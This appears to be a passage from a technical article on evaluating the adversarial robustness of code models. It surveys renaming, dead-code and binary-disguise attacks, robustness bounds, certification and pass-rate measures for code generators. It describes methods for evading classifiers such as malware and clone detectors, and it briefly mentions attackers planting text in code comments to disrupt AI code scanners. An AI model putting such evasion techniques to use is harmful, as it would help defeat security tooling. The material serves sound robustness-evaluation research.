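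This method doesn't work for inserting dead code. A rename replaces a vector already in the input, which has a gradient, but a line that isn't in the program yet has no vector and therefore no gradient. Inserting a line also makes the input longer, which no small step in the embedding space can represent. CARROT's insertion attack must therefore pick lines and positions without gradient guidance, and then check in the same way whether the best candidate lowers p.

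An attacker can partly get around this problem by first inserting a line with a placeholder and then using the gradient at the placeholder to choose its content, much as Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill in the blanks in their sequences of edits. The attacker still has to guess where to insert the line.

### Results on OJ and OJClone

On OJ, the same LSTM can look fairly robust or hardly work at all, depending on which search is used to attack it. The CARROT study ran all three renaming attacks on this model. The third column below is calculated from the accuracies, and the last gives the largest number of candidates each attack could try on one program.

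| Attack on the LSTM | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flipped | Maximum candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | | |
| Random renaming | 76.4% | 20% | 100 |
| MHM | 40.8% | 57% | 2,000 |
| Gradient-guided hill climbing | 7.9% | 92% | 2,000 |

The LSTM withstands renaming on at most 7.9% of all programs, but an evaluator who tried only random renaming would report about three quarters.

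However, random renaming had only 100 tries on the GRU, the LSTM and ASTNN, while the other two attacks had up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates, or up to 20 times as many. Some of the gap between 76.4% and 40.8% may come from the extra tries rather than from MHM's acceptance rule. This effect could be large. In the example with one useful rename in 1,000, going from 100 to 2,000 tries raises the success rate from 10% to 86%.

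MHM and hill climbing had the same limits, so the gap between 40.8% and 7.9% is better evidence that the design of the search matters. But unlike MHM, CARROT's hill climbing both uses gradients to choose names and rejects every step that raises p. An evaluator would also have to run hill climbing with randomly chosen names to find out how much the gradients contribute.

CARROT also lowered the accuracy of CodeBERT, the pre-trained transformer, from 96.9% to 27.7%. CodeBERT kept more of its accuracy than the LSTM did, but still lost about 71% of its correct answers. Its predictions still depended on variable names despite pre-training on a large body of code.

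Gradient guidance also reduces the number of calls to the model. CARROT's attack made 174 calls on average, compared with 457 for MHM. This is connected to its higher success rate, because an attack that stops at the first success makes fewer calls when it succeeds more often. An average can mislead if it covers only successful attacks, because it leaves out every program on which the attack reached its call limit without succeeding. Evaluators should therefore state which programs their average includes. They should also record running time, because a call that returns a gradient takes longer than one that returns only probabilities.

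MHM did better than hill climbing against several models on OJClone, the clone detection benchmark. The likely reason is local optima, which are programs where no single rename lowers p but a combination of renames would. Suppose p is 0.90. Renaming `i` raises it to 0.92, renaming `n` raises it to 0.93, and renaming both lowers it to 0.30. If no other rename lowers p, hill climbing stays at 0.90. MHM accepts the new name for `i` with probability 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8, and if it does, it always accepts the new name for `n`.

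An evaluator can check this explanation by restarting hill climbing several times, each time from a version of the program with a few random renames. If the restarts flip many more answers, local optima were limiting the attack.

Success rates for the same attack also vary between studies. MHM flipped 71.3% of the LSTM's correct answers in the 2020 paper and about 57% in the CARROT study, although both used OJ. The two LSTMs were different networks, with accuracies of 92.9% and 95.6%, and the search limits may also have differed. A claim that a model is robust to MHM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and what the search limits were.

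### Other ways to choose candidates

Gradient attacks on code models are older than both MHM and CARROT. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) presented one called Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). It can be targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses in advance which wrong answer the model should give. A malware writer, for example, needs a scanner to output the label "benign", because being mistaken for another type of malware doesn't help.

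DAMP represents a name as a list with one entry for every name in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current name and 0 for the rest. It calculates the gradient of the model's loss with respect to this list and switches to the name whose gradient entry most favours the attack. It then checks the model's answer and repeats the process if the attack hasn't succeeded. A targeted attack follows the gradient towards the label the attacker wants instead of away from the correct one.

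DAMP and CARROT score names in similar ways, but CARROT also divides by distance. The gradient entry that DAMP uses for a name t equals g · e(t). In the two-dimensional example, this is 1.4 for the name at (1, 1), 1.8 for (3, 0) and 0 for (0, 0), so DAMP would choose (3, 0). Subtracting g · e(s) = 0.6 from each keeps the same order and gives CARROT's scores before the division, which are 0.8, 1.2 and −0.6. After the division, CARROT would choose (1, 1). Dividing by distance prevents an attack from favouring names just because they are far away, where the slope at e(s) is a poor guide. However, a more distant name may change the model's answer more, so neither choice is better for every model.

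Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on three kinds of network, using Java and C# code. It succeeded up to 89% of the time when the attacker aimed for a specific wrong answer, and up to 94% when any wrong answer would do. In one example, code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name, labelled a sorting function "sort" with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", with 99.97% confidence. Restoring the original name and adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` changed it to "escape".

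An edit to one method can also make the model choose wrongly in another. A model had to fill in a missing variable in a C# method and correctly chose `DestinationType`. After DAMP renamed the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the model chose `SourceType` instead. `SourceType` and `DestinationType` have the same type, so the code still compiles, and anyone who accepted the suggestion would introduce a bug.

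*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* introduces CODA, an attack that needs no gradients and few model calls. CODA starts from the model's second most likely label, assuming that this is the easiest wrong answer to reach. It finds training programs with this label that the model classifies correctly, and chooses those most suitable for comparison as references. It then edits the target program to resemble the references, making only changes that preserve the program's behaviour.

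One of the paper's examples is a sorting function with two `for` loops, an array `a` and a length `n`. CodeBERT labels it "sort" with 96.52% confidence. The reference program tests for palindromes and has `while` loops, an array `t` and a length `len`. CODA changes the loops in the sorting function to `while` loops and renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. CodeBERT then labels it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence, although the function still sorts. CARROT and ALERT both failed to flip CodeBERT's label for this function.

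CODA edits structure first, because replacing one kind of loop with another doesn't make code look strange. It then renames variables, preferring names with similar meanings. The structural edits cover loops, branches, arithmetic shorthand such as `i += 1`, and swapping a constant for a variable that holds it. The paper reports that, across 15 combinations of three pre-trained models and five tasks, CODA revealed on average 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT. CODA took about 197 hours in total, compared with 291 for CARROT and 375 for ALERT.

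These results favour CODA, but they don't show that its search is better by that margin, because the three attacks use different edits. CARROT renames variables and inserts dead code, ALERT only renames variables, and CODA renames variables and restructures code. An attack with different edits may find more faults even if its search is no better. A fair test of the search alone would give all three attacks the same edits and the same number of model calls. CODA also needs labelled programs similar to the training data, which an outside attacker may lack.

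ALERT, the attack of Yang and colleagues, searches its natural-looking names in two stages. It first replaces the variables on which the model's prediction depends most, each time choosing the substitute that lowers p furthest. If this greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes a group of renamed programs, keeping the most promising ones. The second search can escape some local optima but requires more calls to the model.

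### Attacks on compiled programs

Renaming variables has no effect on stripped binaries, which are compiled programs from which the developer has removed the names. Security analysts often have to work with these programs, and use similarity models to recognise known functions in them. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models, using eight kinds of transformation to produce 9,565 variants of 620 binaries. The models date from 2016 to 2022, so the results are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how strong the newest models are.

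Most of the variants came from fixed or random transformations, without any search against a particular model. Even these could greatly reduce recall, the share of truly matching functions that a model finds. One transformation moved basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute one after another, to different places in memory and adjusted the jumps between them. This lowered the recall of BinShot, a transformer, from 0.972 to 0.036. The recall of Genius, which works on a graph of the possible paths through a function, only fell from 0.952 to 0.907.

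The ranking changed when the transformation altered that graph. Control-flow flattening, an obfuscation that replaces a function's normal structure with one large switch statement, cut the recall of Genius by 0.673, to 0.279, but BinShot was relatively robust to it. Each model was weak where a transformation disturbed the features it relied on, so an evaluator who knows how a model represents code can decide which attack to try first.

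These variants are all meant to make matching functions look different. Making two unrelated functions look alike is harder, and Uhm and colleagues used a search to do this in an attack on BinShot. The search disguises one function as another in four steps.

1. The attack puts a jump at the start of the function, so that the processor skips whatever comes between the jump and the real code.
2. It draws candidate instructions, for example 20 at a time, from those that are common in the function it wants to imitate.
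3. It asks the model for a similarity score with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the highest score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the score passes the model's threshold for a match or the attack reaches its size limit.

This is a greedy search like CARROT's, but with a different stopping rule for each step. It always adds the best candidate, even if the score falls, and it never removes an instruction.

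Uhm and colleagues tried to make 10,366 functions resemble ten unrelated target functions. With at most 20 instructions, the success rate ranged from 61.1% to 98.3%, depending on the target. With at most 100, it was at least 98.9% for all ten. Successful attacks needed 14.75 instructions on average. At 20 candidates per instruction, that is roughly 300 model calls, which is between the averages for CARROT and MHM.

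The attack needs a similarity score to compare candidates. Uhm and colleagues motivate it with an imagined online service that returns only a yes-or-no decision, so the search could not run as described against that service. They also tested whether an attacker could develop a disguise on one model and use it on another. Most of the disguises developed on BinShot failed against the five other models. Trex, a transformer like BinShot, still answered correctly about 86% of the time on average over the ten functions, though only 68.3% of the time for the worst one. The lowest single figure was 55.7%, for Asm2Vec, which learns from random paths through the code.

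For binaries, generating variants may take longer than calling the model. One group of transformations, which swap, reorder and replace individual instructions, took about 624 hours to produce 597 variants, or around an hour each. A search that needs several hundred such variants of every program would be impractical. Inserting junk instructions behind a jump is much faster, because the tool only has to overwrite space that the compiler left free.

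### Matching the attack to access and budget

The first constraint on the choice of attack is what the model returns.

| Access | Attack to start with | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Random renaming | Needs many calls when adversarial examples are rare |
| Probabilities | MHM, or ALERT if the names must look natural | Several hundred calls per program, and precise probabilities |
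| Probabilities and labelled programs | CODA | Needs suitable reference programs |
| Gradients | CARROT or DAMP | Can get stuck, and gives little guidance on where to insert code |

Developers testing their own model have full access to it and should use gradients, even if they expect attackers to have less access. An outsider without gradients can sometimes collect the model's answers, train an imitation on them and attack the imitation instead. Yefet and colleagues cite this as a reason to take gradient attacks seriously. The weak transfer of attacks from BinShot to other models suggests that this approach won't always work, although an imitation trained on the target model's answers should resemble the target more closely than an unrelated model would.

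With only one or two hundred calls per program, a gradient attack is the best choice. MHM needs more calls. With a few thousand, dividing them between hill climbing with restarts and MHM is better than using them all on one long run, because each can flip programs on which the other gets stuck. If either succeeds, the program counts as flipped in the overall estimate. The evaluator should also give random renaming the same number of calls. If it does nearly as well as the guided search, then either adversarial examples are very common or something is wrong with the search.

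To decide whether the budget was large enough, the evaluator can plot the share of flipped programs against the number of calls. If the curve is still rising at the limit, an attacker with more calls would flip more programs. If it has levelled off, giving the same attack more calls will probably add little, but a different attack may still succeed. For example, the results on the same LSTM were 76.4% for random renaming and 7.9% for CARROT.

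## Estimating the share of inputs an attacker can flip

For each test program, an attack either finds an edited version that the model gets wrong or uses up its budget. A developer wants to know the share of programs that no attacker could flip, but an experiment measures only the share that its attacks failed to flip, which may be much larger.

### True and estimated robustness

For a program x with correct label y, let r(x) be 1 if the model gives the answer y for every program in T^k(x), and 0 otherwise. True robustness, R, is the average of r over the n inputs:

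R = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ).

Suppose the evaluator runs several attacks, together called an attack toolkit, on each input x. Let r̃(x) be 0 if the model is wrong on x or if any attack finds a program in T^k(x) on which the model is wrong, and 1 otherwise. The estimated robustness, R̃, is the average of r̃.

R can never exceed R̃, because they are the averages of r(x) and r̃(x), and r(x) ≤ r̃(x) for every input. If r̃(x) is 0, the evaluator has found a program in T^k(x) that the model gets wrong, so r(x) is also 0. If r̃(x) is 1, r(x) may still be 0, because the search may have missed such a program, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input.

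For example, when Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave one local variable a random name, code2seq's F1 didn't fall, but it fell by 2.5 points when they used the gradient to choose the name.

The inequality holds only if the adversarial examples are valid. Suppose an attack flips 80 of 100 programs, but 10 of the edits change what the program does. The reported R̃ is 20%, yet R could be as high as 30%. The evaluator should discard the 10 invalid examples and rerun the attack on those programs, since it may still find valid ones.

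### Combining attacks

The CARROT study, *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), shows how much testing a second kind of attack can lower a robustness estimate. On OJ, the GRU's accuracy was 6.4% under renaming and 18.9% under dead-code insertion, but it remained correct on only 1.36% of the programs under both. Testing only renaming would have given an accuracy nearly five times as high.

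The two separate figures don't determine the combined one, which could have been anywhere from zero, if no program had survived both attacks, to 6.4%, if every program that survived renaming had also survived dead code. The evaluator therefore has to record the result of every attack on every program.

For the GRU, resistance to one attack barely predicted resistance to the other. About 21% of the programs that survived renaming also survived dead code, compared with 19% of all programs. A second renaming attack would probably have flipped fewer additional programs than dead code did, because it would have succeeded on many that the first had already flipped.

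Running each attack separately still misses some programs an attacker can flip, because a model's prediction can hold under every renaming and every inserted branch but change when the two are combined. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that unrolling while loops had no effect by itself on seq2seq, a recurrent network that predicts function names, but made other edits more damaging. Their eight kinds of edit give 8^5 = 32,768 sequences of five, even before counting the choices of names and strings, so they could test only a random sample. On one Java dataset, the F1 of seq2seq fell from 32.3 to 17.2 under attacks with a single edit, and to 9.8 under attacks with five.

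### How close the estimate is to the truth

The CARROT study describes its estimates as tight, which is right for some models. It also treats a value of R̃ near 1 as a sign that the model is very likely robust, but that doesn't follow from the evidence.

R lies between 0 and R̃, so a low R̃ must be close to R. The GRU's R̃ on OJ is 1.36%, which is at most 1.36 points too high. The estimates for the GRU, the LSTM, ASTNN and LSCNN on defect prediction were nearly zero, so they must also be close to the true values. A high R̃ could be much further off, since R could be anything from 0 to 90% if R̃ is 90%.

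The study's evidence that CARROT's bound is tight is a comparison with random renaming and MHM, which generally gave higher estimates. This shows that CARROT's bound is tighter than theirs, but its distance from R remains unknown.

The comparison went the other way for TBCNN on OJClone, where CARROT's toolkit gave an R̃ of 90.84% and MHM alone gave 54.94%. Every valid attack gives an upper bound on R, so R is at most 54.94%, the lower of the two. Adding MHM to the toolkit might have lowered the estimate further, though not below 45.78%. The toolkit flipped the model's prediction on 9.16% of the pairs and MHM did so on 45.06%, so together they flipped at most 54.22%.

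A simple formula shows why a high R̃ is hard to interpret. Let m be the miss rate, the share of non-robust inputs that the toolkit fails to flip. Then R̃ = R + m(1 − R), which gives

R = (R̃ − m) / (1 − m).

For R̃ = 90%, the true figure depends heavily on m.

| Miss rate m | True robustness R |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

For TBCNN, at least 45.06% of the pairs were non-robust, but the toolkit identified only 9.16% of all pairs as non-robust, so it missed at least 79% of the non-robust ones. Anyone who treated the remaining 90.84% as close enough to 1 would have called the model very likely robust, although an older attack made it fail on nearly half of the pairs.

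The evaluator can measure the miss rate directly on a small problem. They take some short programs, try every single rename, and list the programs that at least one rename flips. Then they run the attack on the same programs, also limited to one rename. If the list has 100 programs and the attack flips 95 of them, its miss rate on this problem is 5%. The rate may well be higher for longer programs and larger k, but a high rate here is already a clear sign that the attack is weak.

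Another option is to set the budget far above what the attack seems to need. Bielik and Vechev used 1,000 iterations for renaming and 300 more for structural edits to get close to the true number of non-robust samples. This only works if the search can reach the remaining adversarial examples, and more calls won't help a hill climb that is stuck in a local optimum.

### Inputs that the model already got wrong

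Under the definition above, an input that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as non-robust, so R̃ can't exceed clean accuracy. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which leaves these inputs out. It is the number of inputs that the attack flipped, divided by the number that the model originally got right. The two measures are related by

R̃ = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

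They can rank models differently, as in this invented example.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 54% | 10% |
| Model B | 95% | 57% | 40% |

Model A has the lower attack success rate, but model B is right more often both with and without an attack. One reason could be that A is right only on easy programs, which are also hard to flip. Accuracy under attack is the better guide for choosing between the two models. The attack success rate is more useful for comparing attacks on the same model.

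Mixing up the two can also inflate a result. Bielik and Vechev tested GNT, a transformer that takes a program's graph as input, on type inference. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 89.3% and its robustness 47.4%. They write that for every second sample, some modification turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. But the 52.6% of samples that weren't robust include the about 10.7% that the model got wrong before any modification, so the attack flipped about 42% of samples.

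If a model can decline to answer, the measure also needs a rule for counting abstentions. Bielik and Vechev count them as robust. One version of GNT scored 99.98% on this measure but abstained on about 70% of the unmodified samples. It gave the right answer under every tested modification on only about 26% of all samples. Both measures are informative, but a model that always abstained would score 100% for robustness and 0% for right answers under every modification.

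Whether to count abstentions as robust depends on their consequences. A type inference tool can leave a variable without a type with little harm to the programmer, but when a malware scanner abstains, someone has to examine the file by hand or decide whether to let it through. An evaluator should always report how often the model abstains, both before and during the attack.

Any model that gives every input the same label is 100% robust under a purely metamorphic test, because the test doesn't check whether labels are correct.

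### Class balance

Requiring a correct prediction doesn't fully solve this problem when one class is much larger than the others. About 93% of the pairs in OJClone are non-clones, so a model that always predicts "not a clone" is right on about 93% of pairs, and no edit can change its predictions. Its R and R̃ are both about 93%, higher than CARROT's estimate for TBCNN, even though it never finds a clone and so has an F1 of 0.

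The LSTM's results on OJClone show the same distortion. Its R̃ was 47.6%, which sounds as if the model still worked about half the time. Under renaming, though, its F1 was 1.3%. In terms of numbers of pairs,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of clones the model finds, FP the number of non-clones it reports as clones, and FN the number of clones it misses.

In a set of 1,500 pairs, of which 100 are clones, an R̃ of 47.6% means that 714 pairs survived and 786 didn't, so FP + FN under renaming was at most 786. With an F1 of 1.3%, the LSTM then recognised at most about 5 of the 100 clones (TP) under attack, so at least 709 of the 714 survivors were non-clones.

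Reporting R̃ separately for each class fixes this. For the LSTM, R̃ is at most 5% for clones and about 51% for non-clones. The equal-weight average of about 28% is more realistic than 47.6%, but such an average can still mislead, because a model that always answers "not a clone" gets 50%.

Separate figures also let the reader pick the class whose inputs an attacker would want to flip. A student who has copied homework wants the detector to miss a clone and gains nothing from a false match, so the relevant figure is R̃ for clones. For a malware scanner, it is R̃ for malicious programs.

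Averages across tasks hide these differences. In the CARROT study, CARROT's renaming attack reduced model performance by 87.2% on average, compared with 75.5% for MHM. These averages combine falls in accuracy on OJ with falls in F1 on other tasks, so they don't measure the share of inputs an attacker can flip. For each task, an evaluator should report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and R̃ for the whole toolkit and for each class. If the classes are uneven, the evaluator should also report F1 before and during the attack.

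### Sampling error

The CARROT evaluation used 2,079 programs, 20% of the OJ test set, for these attacks. If 29 survive, about the GRU's result, R̃ is 1.4%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for shares near 0% or 100%. For a share p of n programs, its ends are

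(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 29 survivors out of 2,079, this gives 1.0% to 2.0%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. With no survivors at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had tested every program in the world. The Wilson interval then runs from 0 to 0.18% for 2,079 programs, and from 0 to 3.7% for 100.

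This interval accounts for the choice of programs but not for the weakness of the attack, so only its upper end bounds R. If R̃ for all programs of this kind is probably below 2.0%, then so is R. But R could be below the lower end, because a better attack could flip the remaining programs too. For TBCNN on OJClone, a larger test set would have given a narrower interval around 90.84%, but R would still have been at most 54.94%.

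The Wilson formula also assumes the inputs are independent. Clone pairs often aren't, because one program can appear in many pairs. In type inference, each position in a program is a separate sample, and Bielik and Vechev's short JavaScript example contains 12 of them. A single rename can change the model's answer at several of these positions, so treating them as 12 independent results makes the interval too narrow. One solution is to resample whole programs with replacement a thousand times or more, calculate R̃ for each resample, and use the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For clone pairs, the evaluator can resample the programs and keep the pairs they form.

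Robustness estimates also vary with the random seed used in training. Bielik and Vechev trained each model three times with different seeds. With ordinary training, the robustness of DeepTyper, a recurrent network for type inference, was 52.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and that of GGNN, a graph network, was 52.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Three runs are too few to tell which of the two is more robust. GNT, their most accurate model, was 4.7 points less robust than GGNN, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

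Attacks such as MHM also make random choices, so the evaluator should repeat them with new seeds. The evaluator can then report the spread between the runs, or count a program as flipped if any run succeeds. The second method gives a lower R̃ but uses more calls, so the stated budget must include all the runs.

### Bounding robustness from below

Attacks can only lower the upper bound. To show that R is at least some value, the evaluator needs proofs that certain inputs are robust. If R_c is the share of inputs with such a proof, then

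R_c ≤ R ≤ R̃.

If the evaluator has proofs of robustness for 40% of the inputs and adversarial examples for another 30%, R is between 40% and 70%, because the remaining 30% have neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

**Trying every edit.** The simplest way to prove that an attacker can't flip the prediction for x is to test every program in T^k(x). For the prime-number function, the 3,000 or so single renames take three seconds at 1,000 predictions per second. If a typical program has ten variables, each with 1,000 candidate names, testing all single renames for a test set of 2,079 programs takes just under six hours. With two renames, each program has about 45 million versions, which take more than twelve hours to test.

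Edits without free parameters are easier to test exhaustively. A program with five `for` loops, each of which can stay as it is or become a `while` loop, has only 32 versions. Testing every version gives an exact result for that set, but not a lower bound for larger sets.

Some models replace every name outside a fixed vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so one test covers an infinite number of names. This doesn't work for models like CodeBERT, which split unfamiliar names into smaller pieces and process the pieces.

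Bielik and Vechev suggest reducing the input by removing the parts of the program that the model doesn't need for a given prediction. For example, to predict the type that `parseInt` returns, the model may need only the function's name and the fact that the call has two arguments. For some samples, so little remains that an evaluator could test every valid renaming. They propose this as an extension of their method and don't report how many samples they could verify.

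**Interval bound propagation.** An evaluator can also check many names in one calculation. They replace each number in a name's embedding with an interval that covers its values for all the allowed names, then calculate, layer by layer, the interval in which each of the network's values must lie. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed name can flip the answer.

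Suppose the allowed names have embeddings at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so they all lie in the square where both coordinates range from 0 to 1. For a name at (a, b), let the correct label's lead over the other label be 2 + a − b. The smallest lead anywhere in the square is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so no allowed name can flip the prediction.

Now let the lead be 0.5 + a − b. The three names have leads of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the model is still robust. But the square also contains the point (0, 1), which matches no name and has a lead of −0.5. The method therefore can't certify this input, even though no allowed name flips the answer. Inputs like this can make the certified share far lower than R.

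The error grows as the calculation gets longer. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. A recurrent network reuses its earlier state at every token, so these errors build up along the program. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that POPQORN, a method for LSTMs and GRUs, reduces them by bounding the functions inside the network with planes instead of intervals. According to the CARROT study, POPQORN worked only for small models and short sequences, such as images of handwritten digits fed to the network piece by piece. Exact solvers avoid the loose bounds but need too much computation for large sequential models, according to the same study.

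*STR-Cert* (2024) found the same difficulty in models that recognise text in images. As the allowed change to the image grew, the share of certified inputs fell faster for models that predict characters one at a time with an LSTM than for a transformer that predicts them all in parallel. Longer text makes the LSTM's calculation longer and its bounds looser. The paper's percentages cover only the inputs that the model classified correctly, so anyone comparing them with R̃ has to multiply them by clean accuracy first.

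Programs are a harder case than short words because many have hundreds of tokens. Bielik and Vechev considered adapting interval methods to renaming in code, but in 2020 they called precise and scalable verification of realistic networks an open problem.

Developers can also use **certified training** to keep a network's intervals narrow. They use the intervals to calculate an upper limit on the loss across all allowed edits, then adjust the weights to lower that limit. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowers the loss only on the examples that an attack has found.

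*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) tests this on an LSTM with a toy task. The network must tell whether the first and last words of a sequence match, while an attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 examples, the LSTM had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test examples. The researchers first had to train it for several epochs without the certified objective, because otherwise it got stuck in a poor solution.

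This shows that an LSTM can carry information across many steps and still be certifiable. But the sequences had only 3 to 10 words, and the task followed a simple rule that didn't depend on anything the attacker could change. Classifying a program of several hundred tokens by the problem it solves is much harder.

Inserting dead code poses a further problem because it shifts all the later tokens, so intervals that belong to fixed positions no longer match the tokens there. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Y. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduces ARC, a method that handles a wider range of edits. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, ARC builds a set of possible inputs from string transformations that the user defines, and certifies the LSTM on that set. "Programmable" in the title describes the transformations,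 not the LSTM's inputs.

**Randomised smoothing** changes the model so that each prediction is a vote. The evaluator makes many random variations of the input, runs the original model on all of them, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a small edit to the input can't change it.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) applies smoothing to images. It counts how many of the varied images the original model assigns to the class with a probability above one half. Because the count comes from a sample, the paper uses a Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives a conservative lower limit for the true share. If 990 out of 1,000 variations pass, the limit is about 98.2% at the 95% confidence level. A further calculation checks whether this limit is high enough for the edits in question.

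Classic smoothing adds random noise to the numbers in the input and certifies against small numerical changes. *TSS* (2020) points out that this fails for edits that preserve meaning, such as rotating an image, which changes most of its pixels by a large amount. Smoothing therefore has to use random edits of the same kind as the attacker's.

For code, the variations could be random renames. Suppose the smoothed model replaces each variable name, with probability 0.9, by a random name from a pool that the attacker can't use. If the attacker renames k variables, there is a 0.9^k chance that random names cover all of them, and then the original and the attacked program look identical to the model. The attack can therefore lower the correct label's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9^k. Starting from a lower limit of 98.2%, the share stays above 50% for up to six renames:

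0.982 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.513.

With seven renames, the guarantee is gone, since the same calculation gives 0.460.

This example only illustrates the arithmetic, but it also shows two drawbacks of smoothing. The model has to remain accurate when 90% of the names are random, and each prediction takes 1,000 calls. But smoothing works with a network of any size or design, because it uses only the network's outputs. The certificate applies to the smoothed model and doesn't bound the robustness of the original one. It also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

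*General Lipschitz*, *TSS* and *STR-Cert* deal with images, and the toy LSTM task uses sequences of words. Their results are evidence that the methods can work, but they don't give R_c for any model that processes programs. For most evaluations of code models, the practical choice is to try every edit in a small set and use attacks for the rest.

### A reporting template

The main result should mention the attacks, as in "these attacks failed to flip 13% of the programs", because "the model is 13% robust" would give a value for R that no attack can establish. The entries below are for an invented classifier of OJ programs.

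| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 programs, drawn at random from the test set |
| Allowed edits | Up to 10 edits per program: renaming local variables (5,000 candidate names) and inserting dead branches (200 templates) |
| Attacks and budget | Gradient-guided renaming, MHM and dead-code insertion, with 2,000 calls each per program |
| Validity | All adversarial examples compile and pass the tests; reading 50 by hand revealed no errors |
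| Clean accuracy | 1,900 of 2,000 (95.0%) |
| Accuracy under each attack | Gradient-guided renaming 25.0%, MHM 31.5%, dead code 40.0% |
| R̃ for the whole toolkit, over all inputs | 260 of 2,000 (13.0%), 95% interval 11.6% to 14.5% |
| Attack success rate, over inputs originally right | 1,640 of 1,900 (86.3%) |
| R̃ by class | From 0 of 19 programs in the worst class to 9 of 19 in the best |
| F1 before and under attack | Not needed, because the classes are equally large |
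| Abstentions | None; the model always answers |
| Effect of more calls | The last 500 calls of each attack flipped 4 more programs in total |
| Random variation | One trained model; three attack seeds gave an R̃ of 12.8% to 13.3% |
| Lower bound on R | None for the full set of edits; an exhaustive test of single renames found 1,100 of 2,000 programs (55.0%) robust |

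## Measuring models that write code and coding agents

A prompt for code can have many correct answers, so evaluators run a model's output against tests instead of comparing it with a label, as they would for a classifier. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which CodeGen, a language model trained on code, was prompted for a Python function, `remove_lowercase`, that removes the lowercase letters from a string. CodeGen wrote it correctly. When the researchers changed the name in the prompt to `removeLowercase`, CodeGen instead wrote a function that converts the string to lowercase.

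The tests have to be updated to match the edit. If they still call `remove_lowercase` after the renaming, even a correct answer fails. Tests can also be faulty from the start. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit of 731 tasks for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and change code in a loop. The audit led to 480 tasks being repaired or removed, partly because the grade did not always reflect whether the solution was correct.

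Many of these models are available only through a service that returns text, which rules out gradient attacks such as CARROT's. A single agent run can also take many model calls, so searching thousands of candidate edits per program takes a lot of computation. Evaluators therefore mostly pick edits at random. A stronger search could find more failures, so the pass rates they report are upper bounds on the pass rates under a stronger attack.

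Tests of these models use the same kinds of edits as tests of classifiers, plus changes to the English description of the task. *GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity, September 2026), an article from the security company ESET, reports that attackers have placed text in code comments to disrupt AI code scanners, but this is a different problem from behaviour-preserving edits.

### Pass@1, robust pass rate and relative drop

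The usual measure for generated code is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes all the tests. If the model writes n answers to a problem and c of them pass, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, this is simply c/n, the share of answers that pass.

Wang and colleagues extend this to edited prompts. They make s edited versions of each prompt, and the robust pass rate, RP@1, is the share of problems for which the model solves all s versions. The relative drop compares it with the ordinary pass rate:

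RD@1 = 1 − RP@1 / Pass@1.

Their results for the largest CodeGen model, with 16 billion parameters, show how the measures work. The problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and each prompt includes the first half of a correct solution. Wang and colleagues edited this half in six ways: inserting dead code, swapping operands, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and renaming a variable by three methods. They made five random versions of each edit, so the model had to solve up to 30 versions of a problem. The counts below follow from the published rates.

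| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 90 / 164 | 54.9% |
| RP@1 | 26 / 164 | 15.9% |
| RD@1 | 1 − 26 / 90 | 71.1% |

Layout changes, such as blank lines and split lines, gave an RD@1 of only 35.6% on the same half-finished solutions. This test also used six kinds of edit with five versions each, so the number of versions doesn't explain the difference in RD@1.

Edits can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which RD@1 alone does not show. Wang and colleagues use a third measure, Robust Relative, to count changes in both directions. It was 47.0% here, or 77 problems. If CodeGen also solved the original versions of all 26 robust problems, then 64 of the 77 went from right to wrong, and 13 went from wrong to right on at least one edited version.

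RP@1 and RD@1 can rank models differently, for the same reason that accuracy under attack and attack success rate can. When Wang and colleagues edited the English descriptions, a CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters had a higher RP@1 than InCoder, a code model of the same size (10.4% against 6.7%), but it also had a larger relative drop, RD@1 (60.5% against 56.0%).

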